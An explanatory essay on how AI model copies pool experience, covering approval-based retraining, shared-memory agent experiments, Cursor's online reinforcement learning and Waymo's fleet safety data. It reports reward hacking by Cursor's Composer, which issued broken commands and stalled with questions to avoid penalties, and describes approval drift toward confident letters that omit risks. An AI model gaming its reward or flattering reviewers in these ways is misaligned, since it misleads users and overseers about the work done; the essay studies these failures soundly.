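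Such a fleet could still gather experience quickly. If an attempt at loading a dishwasher takes ten minutes, 10,000 attempts would take one robot 69 days without a break, but 1,000 robots only 100 minutes. When one robot does better than another, though, the engineers can't easily tell whether it used a better method or had an easier dishwasher, and they would need many more attempts to find out.

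The tax advisers have the same problem, because no client will let a firm file the same return 10,000 times. Their copies must learn from similar cases instead, so the calculation with 10,000 attempts applies to a type of case, such as farmhouses with a home office. The selection signal is also slower and less complete, because a tax office may take a year to question a return and never questions many of the bad ones. If the firm treats every unquestioned return as a success, it will train its copies on many undetected mistakes.

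### When success chooses the data

AlphaGo's training rules show how small the step from imitation to something else can be. In the imitation stage, the network saw a position *s* and the move *a* that a human had played, and its weights moved in the direction

∇log *p*(*a* | *s*),

which makes the human's move more likely. In the self-play stage, the network played the move itself, and its weights moved in the direction

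*z* ∇log *p*(*a* | *s*),

where *z* is +1 if it went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. Without *z*, the average push would be zero, as it is for any model that trains on its own unselected output. With *z*, the average push is towards winning more games, and nothing in the rule refers to what a human would do.

The same is true of an AI tax adviser that trains on accepted returns. Its letters may still sound human, because it began as an imitator and each round of training changes it only a limited amount, but the safety argument from imitation no longer applies to it.

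### Selection by human approval

A firm might try to avoid this by having people select the training data. For example, a senior adviser reads the copies' draft letters, and the engineers train only on the ones she approves. Whether this keeps the system an imitator depends on how much she rejects and how many times the firm repeats the process.

Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the model writes draft *x*, *a*(*x*) for the chance that she approves it, and *ā* for the share of all drafts she approves. A model that imitates the approved drafts exactly will write *x* with probability

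*p*(*x*) *a*(*x*) / *ā*.

Since *a*(*x*) can't be more than one, a single round can make a draft at most 1/*ā* times as likely. If she approves nine drafts out of ten, no draft becomes more than 1.11 times as likely, so the model changes little. If she keeps only the best draft in 1,000, the best kind of draft can become 1,000 times as likely in one round.

Even gentle selection adds up over many rounds. If she approves nine drafts out of ten, fifty rounds could make some kinds of letter up to 194 times as common. Suppose she approves 99 per cent of letters that sound confident and leave out the risks, but only 90 per cent of careful letters, because the caveats make them harder to read. If 1 per cent of the letters are the confident kind at first, most will be after 49 rounds. That takes four years if the firm retrains its model monthly, or seven weeks if it retrains daily.

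Training on approval can also improve the copies beyond human ability. A reviewer can often recognise an excellent solution she would never have found herself, just as people can see that a crossword answer fits a clue they couldn't solve. If 10,000 attempts contain one such solution and she approves it, every copy can learn it. Her approval then limits the copies only to what she can recognise as good, which may be well above what any person can do.

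No firm would pay her to review drafts in the way that would keep the model an imitator of her. She would have to approve each draft in proportion to how much more likely she is than the model to write it. She would reject some brilliant letters because she would never have thought of them, and keep a few mediocre ones because she writes letters like that on a bad day.

The firm could instead ask her to write the letter herself whenever a draft isn't good enough, and train only on what she writes. The model would still learn from human demonstrations, but its 1,000 copies would learn no faster than she can write.

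## Experiments with memory shared between agents

If a firm retrains its AI tax advisers once a month, something that one copy learns on the 2nd can't help the others until the month ends. Shared memory avoids the wait by leaving the weights frozen and passing lessons on as text. Researchers test it with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser. The process usually goes like this:

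1. An agent finishes a task, and a test or a judge decides how well it did.
2. A language model condenses the trajectory into a short entry for the store.
3. When another agent starts a task, software searches the store for the most similar entries.
4. The agent reads the best few entries and acts on them, or ignores them.

Suppose an AI tax adviser claims relief for an office in a farmhouse, and the tax office accepts the return. The inspector may not have checked the claim, and if it was wrong, the shared memory gains a bad lesson. Even if the claim was valid, the condensed entry might leave out the fact that made it valid, which is that the farm was a partnership. If the next client calls her farm a smallholding, the search might miss the entry. If the search does find it, the copy might apply it to a client it doesn't fit. If each of these four steps goes right nine times in ten, independently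 of the others, only about two-thirds of lessons make it through all four.

### Other agents' experience or an agent's own

An agent with shared memory may beat an agent with no memory because notes of any kind help. To measure the value of pooling, researchers need to compare the agent with shared memory to one that keeps notes only on its own work.

In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test ShareMem, a system that lets agents read notes from other users' agents. They simulated 20 users, each with a separate agent, and tested the agents on Mind2Web, a benchmark in which an agent looks at recorded web pages and has to choose the right button or field, and the right action, at each step. One model, Qwen 3.6-27B, got 36.9 per cent of steps right with no memory, 43.1 per cent with its own notes, and 47.2 per cent when it could also read other agents' notes.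 Across four models, sharing added 2.4 to 4.1 points over the agents' own notes. The gains were smaller on tests of personal assistance (1.3 to 2.5 points) and of coding over several sessions (0.2 to 2.9 points).

The Mind2Web set-up favoured sharing, because each agent faced websites on which it had no notes of its own. Hu and colleagues then divided the same practice tasks among the users differently. The gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 when agents had their own notes on the right website for about half of the test tasks, and to −0.1 when they had them for 99 per cent. Other agents' notes helped only where an agent had none of its own. On this evidence, an AI tax adviser would benefit from the shared store when it met its first farmer, but not after a year of working for farmers.

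Even the 4.1 points came from human experience, because the notes summarised demonstrations by people. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with a model's own attempts, including its mistakes, the score with sharing fell from 46.6 to 40.7 per cent. The score when agents used only their own notes fell from 41.9 to 40.4, so the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Agents seem to learn little from each other's unchecked work, much as a model learns little from training on its own unselected output.

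In another version, the agents started with an empty store and filled it as they worked. They kept an attempt only if a large enough share of its steps were correct.

| Share of steps an attempt had to get right | Attempts kept, with sharing | Score, own notes only | Score, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 37.3% | 37.9% |
| 75% | 80 | 37.1% | 38.9% |
| 90% | 43 | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| 99.9% | 34 | 34.7% | 37.8% |

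Stricter checks raised the advantage of sharing from 0.7 points to 3.1, mostly because the agents that worked alone ran out of attempts that passed. But the best score, 39.0 per cent, was only about two points above the same model's score with no memory. The check also relied on people, since Mind2Web counts a step as right when it matches what a human demonstrator did. A perfect score would mean matching the demonstrators at every step, so this benchmark can't show agents surpassing the people they copy.

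In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested memory sharing using notes that agents made from their own work. They used GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning and tool use. Three agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, each practised on questions of a different difficulty. Each attempt became either a note on what had worked or a warning about what had failed, and the shared version left out the answer. Li and colleagues then froze the notes and gave the agents 301 new questions.

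| Notes the agent could read | Questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 48.2% |
| Its own | 141 | 46.8% |
| Other agents' | 153 | 50.8% |
| Both | 157 | 52.2% |

In Li and colleagues' results, other agents' notes appear to have contributed more than an agent's own, although they conclude the opposite. An agent with both gave 16 more correct answers than one without other agents' notes, and four more than one without its own.

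Chance could explain much of this. In a separate test on 45 questions, changing either of two settings lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points, even though the agents received the same notes. Those swings would fit a fifth of all answers changing between identical runs. At that rate, a difference of about eight answers in 301 is ordinary, a gap of 16 is suggestive, and the gap of 12 between full memory and none is weaker evidence. Notes can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tried five other memory systems with this model, and all five got between 2 and 19 fewer answers right than no memory.

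### Working on the same question, and across a population

Copies can also share notes in the middle of a task. In *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), three teams of agents worked on the same question at once and read each other's intermediate results, such as a table one team had extracted from a web page. The shared memory lasts only for that question. Each team can already see its own earlier steps, so comparing these teams with teams that don't share comes close to isolating the value of other teams' work.

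With Qwen3-32B, sharing raised accuracy on GAIA from 24.8 to 30.4 per cent and cut the average time per question from 26 minutes to 15. With the stronger GPT-5.1, sharing mainly kept the model from doing the same work three times. The average time fell from 17 minutes to 13, but accuracy rose only from 47.9 to 49.1 per cent, or two more questions out of 165.

Fioresi and colleagues also report that 69 per cent of the results that teams looked up came from a different team, which they take as a sign that the memory keeps widely useful results. But when three teams write equally often, two-thirds of the entries each team can look up come from the other two, so picking at random would give nearly the same figure.

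*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest store, which 34 different language models read from. The software cuts successful trajectories into pieces of up to five steps without condensing them, and an agent retrieves the piece whose starting situation most resembles its own. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-only world, the average success rate rose from 47 per cent without the store to 55 per cent with it. It reached 64 per cent when a second model, trained on which pieces had helped, chose among the search results. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, the rate rose from 18.2 to 20.5 per cent, or two more tasks out of 88.

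Kim and colleagues compared models using the store only with models that had no memory, never with models that had a memory of their own attempts. All but two of the 34 models had contributed less than 0.1% of the ALFWorld store, so almost everything they read came from others. The same amount of their own experience might have helped just as much.

More than three-quarters of the ALFWorld store also came from a single model that the benchmark's creators had already trained for these chores. Part of the gain may therefore come from other agents using that specialist's experience. That doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because 31 minor contributors supplied only 1.4 per cent of the store but 32 per cent of the pieces that agents retrieved. Pieces from strong models helped only slightly more than pieces from weak ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

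### Larger pools

A pool can grow because more agents write to it, because it covers more experience, or because its entries describe the same experience at greater length. These three kinds of growth have quite different effects.

Fioresi and colleagues varied the number of teams working on each GAIA question:

| Teams | Accuracy without sharing | Accuracy with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 28.5% |
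| 3 | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| 5 | 25.4% | 31.6% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 29.1% |

Sharing memory helped by roughly the same amount at every size. Going from five teams to ten lowered accuracy with or without sharing.

In XferAgent, one agent kept its own notes throughout and also read those of a group, which grew from two contributors to four and then eight, including itself. Its accuracy on 60 questions, averaged over three levels of difficulty, rose from 40 to 47 to 55 per cent. Each contributor had practised on 20 questions, so adding contributors also added practice, and Li and colleagues can't separate the two effects. The distinction would matter little to a firm, because extra copies also bring extra cases. The small number of questions is more of a problem. At the hardest level, the score doubled because the agent went from two right answers out of 13 to four.

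Kim and colleagues tested their store at sizes from a tenth to the whole. On ALFWorld, success improved with every increase. On WebArena, it dipped when the store was at half size, then reached its best level, 20.9 per cent, with the full store. They attribute the dip to a medium-sized store having plenty of pieces that look relevant but too few that are.

Hu and colleagues found that a larger pool can be worse. In their coding test, they compared a store that only grew with one that a language model tidied by merging, replacing and deleting entries.

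| Group of users | Entries, tidied store | Score | Entries, growing store | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 69.3 | 462 | 62.7 |
| Second | 17 | 66.9 | 467 | 65.7 |
| Third | 1 | 71.7 | 493 | 68.6 |

An agent reads at most five entries per task, so near-duplicates can crowd out more useful ones. The growing stores averaged seven to nine entries per cluster of similarly worded entries. Both kinds of store drew on the same coding sessions, so the growing stores contained more text but covered no more experience. The result suggests that untidy notes can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that agents get worse as they pool more cases. Size also wasn't the only difference between the stores, because the model that wrote entries for the growing ones couldn't see the existing entries.

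The store with one entry scored highest in the table. Perhaps those users had little to teach each other beyond one general procedure.

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents over long sequences of tasks and found that a smaller team could beat a larger one in the long run if its memory made better use of past experience. The agents cooperate on each task, so a larger team also spends more effort on coordination. A thousand tax advisers with separate clients would avoid most of that effort.

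Systems like these can pass a lesson from the copy that learned it to a copy that needs it, but they aren't built to find lessons that no single copy learned. They read only a few entries at a time, which limits what they can learn from even a huge store. Detecting a drug's rare side effect, for example, takes more than five patient records. A program would have to compare records across the whole store and write down what it found, but ShareMem's tidying step looks at no more than five neighbours of each change.

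### Notes that mislead

In Fioresi and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.1, teams of agents that shared every intermediate step scored 44.2 per cent on the GAIA benchmark, while teams that shared nothing scored 47.9 per cent. The best system used a small trained model to decide what to store, and scored 49.1 per cent. In a test on a second benchmark, this filter rejected only 15 per cent of steps. Either those steps cause most of the harm, or luck accounts for part of the difference between filtered and unfiltered sharing, which is eight questions on GAIA.

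Searching by similarity alone also brings in material from the wrong setting. In one ShareMem test, only 59 per cent of the entries that agents received were about the website they were using. Searching for entries from the same website first raised this to 95 per cent but improved the score by only 0.7 points, so some of the entries from other websites must have been useful, or at least harmless.

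The most worrying failures happen after a search has worked as intended. Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences as well as their procedures. They labelled each preference with its owner and told the agents not to let other people's preferences override the current user's. Some agents still let this happen, in 235 confirmed cases out of 6,809 failed personal assistance tasks where they had seen other people's preferences. In the coding test, it was 166 of 4,904, and one model, Gemma, did it in nearly 11 per cent of its failures. These counts rely on a language model as judge, though it had to reach the same verdict three times.

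An AI tax adviser might learn that one client prefers to defer income and apply this to another client who needs the income now. To prevent this, ShareMem would share the procedure, including a reminder to check the client's preference, but keep the preference in that client's file.

### Agents that rewrite their own tools

A note helps only if an agent finds it and acts on it, whereas a lesson that changes an agent's software applies every time the agent runs. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let coding agents improve their own tools, instructions and working methods while the weights of the underlying models stayed fixed.

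Each round starts with two agents from an archive. The software picks those with the highest values of

performance × √novelty,

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its four most similar rivals solve. Both agents then receive a pooled record of the changes each has made to its own code, an attempt by each at a task it had failed, and the results. A language model reads the record and suggests improvements, and each agent rewrites its own code accordingly. New versions that still work join the archive.

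The comparison system was the same in most respects, but each agent learned only from its own record. Both systems produced about 60 agents for the first benchmark and 40 for the second, and they followed the same schedule of models.

| Benchmark | Own record only | Pooled records | Best framework designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 56.7% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
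| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 68.3% | 88.3% | 52.0% |

These are the largest gains from pooling in any of the experiments with frozen weights, with only two agents sharing at a time. The Polyglot result is more convincing, because the agents evolved on 10 tasks before being tested on 50 new ones, and developers rarely train coding models on that benchmark. The improvements also carried over when Weng and colleagues switched the underlying model, as one would expect of better tools.

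The last column's comparison is with agent frameworks that people designed, not with human programmers. Those frameworks ran on GPT-5, while the evolving agents finished on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models may explain part of the difference. The first two columns use matching models, so the gap between them is a fairer indication of what pooling adds.

Code also suits this method unusually well because a program either runs or fails. A benchmark can test each new version within hours, while feedback on tax advice comes much more slowly.

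### Whether shared notes can carry new concepts

The sceptics who think a frozen model can't learn linear algebra from a textbook would expect notes from other copies to work no better. None of these experiments contradicts them, because the models already had the concepts involved, and the notes covered things such as which button to press, where to look for an apple, or which source to check.

In a test closer to the question, Kim and colleagues gave a single model, GPT-OSS 20B, access to successful trajectories from the same tasks it was tested on, to see how much the memory store could help at best.

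| Benchmark | No store | Trajectories from other tasks | Trajectories from the same tasks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20.1% | 34.3% | 38.7% |
| WebArena | 16.6% | 20.0% | 40.4% |

On WebArena, the model got only about a seventh of the possible benefit from trajectories it had to adapt to a new task. This fits the view that a frozen model is much better at copying a solution than at learning from it. On ALFWorld it got about three-quarters of the benefit, but the household chores there are very similar to one another. The test used one run of one fairly weak model, so a stronger model might adapt other agents' solutions better.

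Weng and colleagues' results give the sceptics' opponents more support, because their agents' improvements built on each other over 20 or 30 rounds. But a better search tool or a more careful testing routine uses ideas that appear many times in any coding model's training data. The evidence would be stronger if the agents developed an idea that was missing from their training data and later agents relied on it.

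A good test would use an invented subject, such as the law of an imaginary country, where each new idea depends on earlier ones. That would also address the possibility, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, that the models had already seen some of the test material in training and the shared notes only helped them recall it. XferAgent already records which shared notes an agent was reading when it produced a new one. Researchers could use these records to trace chains of notes and check whether the tenth note in a chain lets an agent solve problems that it can't solve with the first nine.

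To learn whether pooling had carried the agents past any human, researchers would have to give the same test to skilled people who could study the subject for as long as they liked. Even perfect scores on most of the present benchmarks wouldn't settle the question, because anyone can do the tasks, such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a table.

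## Observations of deployed products and vehicle fleets

Some companies already retrain a model on what its copies do for customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published how often it updates two of its models and how users responded. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its cars' mileage and crashes. Neither company was trying to measure pooling, and most of the figures are self-reported, but they come from copies working for real customers on a far larger scale than any benchmark.

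### Retraining a code editor every two hours

Cursor's Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next in a file, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the guess. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion it shows produces a selection signal without extra work, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

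Cursor turns that signal into a reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best if it makes only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of success. The weights then move by much the same rule as AlphaGo's did in self-play, with this reward in place of the win or loss.

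The training rule needs data from the current version of the model, so after each training step Cursor has to deploy the new weights and wait to see what users accept. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests to come in.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Programmers no doubt welcome fewer interruptions, but the figures don't show that the model can write code its predecessor couldn't.

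### Small gains that one user could never detect

Cursor has extended the method to Composer, a model that does longer programming jobs by reading files and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of word fragments from users' sessions, infers from the users' reactions which of the model's actions were good, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it to users if it passes.

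When Cursor compared model versions on live users, the improved model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and waiting time by 10.3 per cent.

Gains this small are hard to find without pooling. If half of the old version's edits survived, the improvement would raise the share to about 51.1 per cent. Telling the two versions apart by the usual statistical standards would then take around 30,000 edits from each. A programmer who asks for 50 edits a day would need more than three years to supply all of them, while 1,200 programmers could do it in a day. Jackson and colleagues also found that the training signal is noisy and that the model needs large batches to make progress.

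Their figures don't show how much the pooled experience achieved. The figures come without a margin of error or the number of updates behind the gains, and there was no comparison group whose copies learned only from their own users. Bigger improvements may come from other sources. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it attributed the model's improvements to larger-scale training, better practice environments and new learning methods, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Cursor*.

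Composer is also a poor proxy for an imitator, because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks before training it on users' reactions.

### Tricks that spread to every copy

Composer also learned things that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which the model issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failure. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that the model was making fewer edits over time, and they changed the reward.

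Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job. Pooling makes this worse in one respect, because every user gets the same trick with the next update. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make reward hacking easier to catch, since people trying to finish their work complain when a model cheats.

That argument is persuasive for failures that users notice. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, soon enough to catch a program that won't run but not a security hole that somebody exploits a year later. An edit with such a hole would stay in the codebase and count as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer jobs, because users will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

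### Experience that stays with one customer

An assistant that remembers a user's previous sessions pools that experience across customers only if other customers' copies can read its notes or the company trains its next model on the conversations. Pooling can therefore depend as much on the company's data policy as on its software.

Cursor is also exploring an intermediate arrangement, in which versions of Composer for particular organisations would learn from the people who work there. A bank's programmers could then share what their copies learned without passing any of it to a rival bank, though they would miss what the rival's copies had learned.

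In September 2025, Jain described Cursor's approach as unusual. He wrote that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model only every few months. Providers could have changed these practices since then without users noticing.

### Three hundred lifetimes of driving

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives the company's estimate that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime. The fleet's experience therefore comes to

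271,300,000 / 850,000 ≈ 319 lifetimes.

This figure measures distance and indicates little about variety. A fleet that covers the same few cities every day can encounter many drivers who run red lights but no snowdrifts, and a person who drives for fifty years usually sees more kinds of road.

The count of road miles also leaves out most of the software's practice, which is simulated. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's simulated driving at tens of billions of miles, dozens of times the real distance. The simulated traffic reacts to what the car does, so the software can train by reinforcement learning on events too rare or dangerous to practise on the road. An AI critic marks bad driving both in simulation and on the road, so Waymo has a selection signal without having to wait for crashes.

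Waymo's cars share a memory as well. Their detailed maps, which the company updates continuously, tell each car about a junction before it arrives.

### Safer than typical drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police records for human drivers in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers, and 96 per cent fewer between vehicles at intersections. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

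Waymo's researchers later adjusted the comparison for time of day, because people crash far more often late at night, when Waymo's cars do a relatively large share of their driving. With this adjustment, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (*Do time of day and day of week matter*).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles and described it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the crash reports, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures.

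| Analysis | Crashes counted | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | Reportable to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

The results vary by city. The institute found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had little data. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

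Other factors also complicate the comparison. Waymo's headline figures exclude freeways, and its cars can ask a human for advice in confusing situations. In California, the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), so fewer people are on board to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82 per cent.

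Infobae reports that some critics say comparing new cars full of sensors with the ordinary mix of cars on the road mainly shows that automatic braking works. An analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this criticism. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and still 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

### The best driver is hard to find

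All of these comparisons are with typical drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo chose that benchmark to measure how its cars change the existing level of safety. Testing the individual bound would require comparing the cars with the best driver alive.

Waymo has compared its software in simulated emergencies with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Waymo can't turn this comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

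A single driver's record wouldn't help either. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.57 in a lifetime of 850,000 miles of driving. If crashes happen at random at that rate, 57 per cent of drivers as safe as a Waymo would never have one. A person with a spotless record might be safer than a Waymo, equally safe, or less safe but lucky. Researchers would have to choose a large group of excellent drivers in advance and follow them for a combined hundreds of millions of miles.

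The crash data can't show whether Waymo has passed the individual bound. Even if it has, pooling may not be the reason. Its cars use lasers and radar to see in every direction at once, which no human driver can do, and a separate safety system checks the route the driving software proposes and can overrule it. A fleet that never pooled experience would have these advantages too.

### Forty times the mileage, about the same advantage

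Waymo's fleet had most of its present safety advantage over typical human drivers after about eight lifetimes of driverless driving, and the next 310 made little visible difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The reduction was 82 per cent in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles, and 82 per cent again at 271 million. If pooled miles were the main cause of Waymo's safety, its advantage ought to have grown with its mileage.

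This doesn't prove that the cars stopped learning. They had years of supervised testing and simulation before those eight lifetimes, and have since moved into new areas, which may be harder. The researchers also changed how they calculate the human benchmark. Each percentage is cumulative, which hides recent changes. Still, the latest 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the rest to leave the total at 82 per cent.

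The software may also be unable to prevent many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog USA's account of the IIHS study, so most of these collisions are probably other people driving into a Waymo. Sharing experience across Waymo's cars would not make those drivers more attentive.

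A better test would freeze one version of the software, let another learn from the whole fleet's data, and run both on the same streets with the same sensors. Waymo groups all its software and hardware versions in most of its safety research, partly because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

### From lesson to update

In Waymo (2023), the company described its software updates "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". This sounds like Hinton's remark that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. But Waymo has to build and test an update first, so teaching the fleet to handle a new situation takes longer than ordering every car off the freeway. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), the company suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because it needed to fix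 how its cars handled roadworks.

Cursor updates its models much faster than vehicle fleets are updated, taking about two hours for Tab and five for Composer, and a bad line of code is easier to undo than a crash. Copying the weights takes far less time. Cursor spends those hours waiting for users to react, collecting enough reactions to average out the noise, and checking that the new version isn't worse.

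Even then, as with averaged weights, a lesson that only one copy has encountered may have no noticeable effect on the next version. The five-hour cycle is how long a lesson takes to spread once thousands of users have taught it.

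## Estimates of how fast pooling could pass the best human

Cursor can send a lesson to every copy of its Tab model in about two hours, but each update may teach the copies very little, so they may not pass the best human soon. Forecasts of how long that would take are mostly informal, and they differ widely because forecasters disagree about how much experience a model needs and how much of it many copies can gather at once.

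### One model that learns every job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast and writes about AI, has made a prominent case for the fast view. *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The central model, "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn. It could do better than averaging weights, for example by reading the copies' summaries or editing its own weights to insert a particular lesson. Patel says he is 25 per cent sure that this is roughly how such firms will work. His scenario assumes AIs that can already do almost anything a person can.

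In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes a model whose copies take different jobs across the economy, learn each job as a person does, and combine what they learn. The model would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Patel thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence even without further improvements to its algorithms, and he calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

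For this to happen, the model must learn on the job as easily as a person, and Patel argues that today's models can't. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. A reader who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI researchers to speed up the work. In *AI 2027*, developers reach this ability gradually by fine-tuning models on new job experience every week, then every day.

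Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar plan to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. He would release something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but learns quickly, and it would become a programmer or a doctor by trial and error at work. Patel then asked whether copies that did this in every job and merged their knowledge would amount to a superintelligence. Sutskever instead discussed economic growth, which he said could be very rapid, though its pace was hard to predict because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He therefore supports learning from deployment, but the inference that merged experience would produce superintelligence is mainly Patel's.

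### Models that need far more practice than people

Patel also argues that current models learn inefficiently. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million word fragments before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this a nearly million-fold difference. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on ten trillion fragments and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

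His other comparisons give smaller ratios. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if her 16 years of earlier experience count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

Larger models learn more from each example, so growth might seem to solve the problem. Patel uses the formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to argue that it can't. A model with *P* weights, trained on *D* word fragments, has a loss of about

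*E* + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

For an infinitely large model, the middle term would be zero, so the model could reach the same loss with less data. If the original model split its computing budget optimally between size and data, the published exponents of about 0.34 and 0.28 imply that the infinite model would need 8 or 9 times less data. Patel rounds this to 10, which is still much smaller than the gap with humans.

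Readers who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site questioned using loss as a measure. People are worse than language models at predicting the next word, so they would need more than a lifetime of reading to match a model's loss. Lower loss could also suddenly improve some other ability, including the ability to learn. These objections weaken the million-fold figure, but they don't explain why self-driving cars need so much practice.

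Sutskever agrees that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He doesn't think evolution explains all of the difference, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and our ancestors did neither. He thinks this suggests that a better general learning method exists and that somebody could build it.

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects automated AI researchers to find such a method. It argues that a training algorithm can work on many tasks even if each network it trains can't. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train networks for both games. An efficient algorithm developed on computer tasks would therefore probably work in other jobs too. This is a good reason to expect a new algorithm to transfer, but it's weaker evidence about how soon one will be found. Forethought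 admits that it's unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to.

Efficient learning might also take a lot of computation, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as efficiently as a brain on the same amount of computation, developers would already have enough computers to make it vastly superhuman. If it needed much more computation than a brain, pooling could still be slow.

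### Experience that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better learning doesn't help with most jobs because there is almost nothing to learn from. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but hardly any complete records of someone doing it. Programming is an exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself.

Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. A simulated market would have to include what customers and rivals want, and they often reveal this only when someone offers them a real product. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy for each game, and the plan is usually useless within five minutes.

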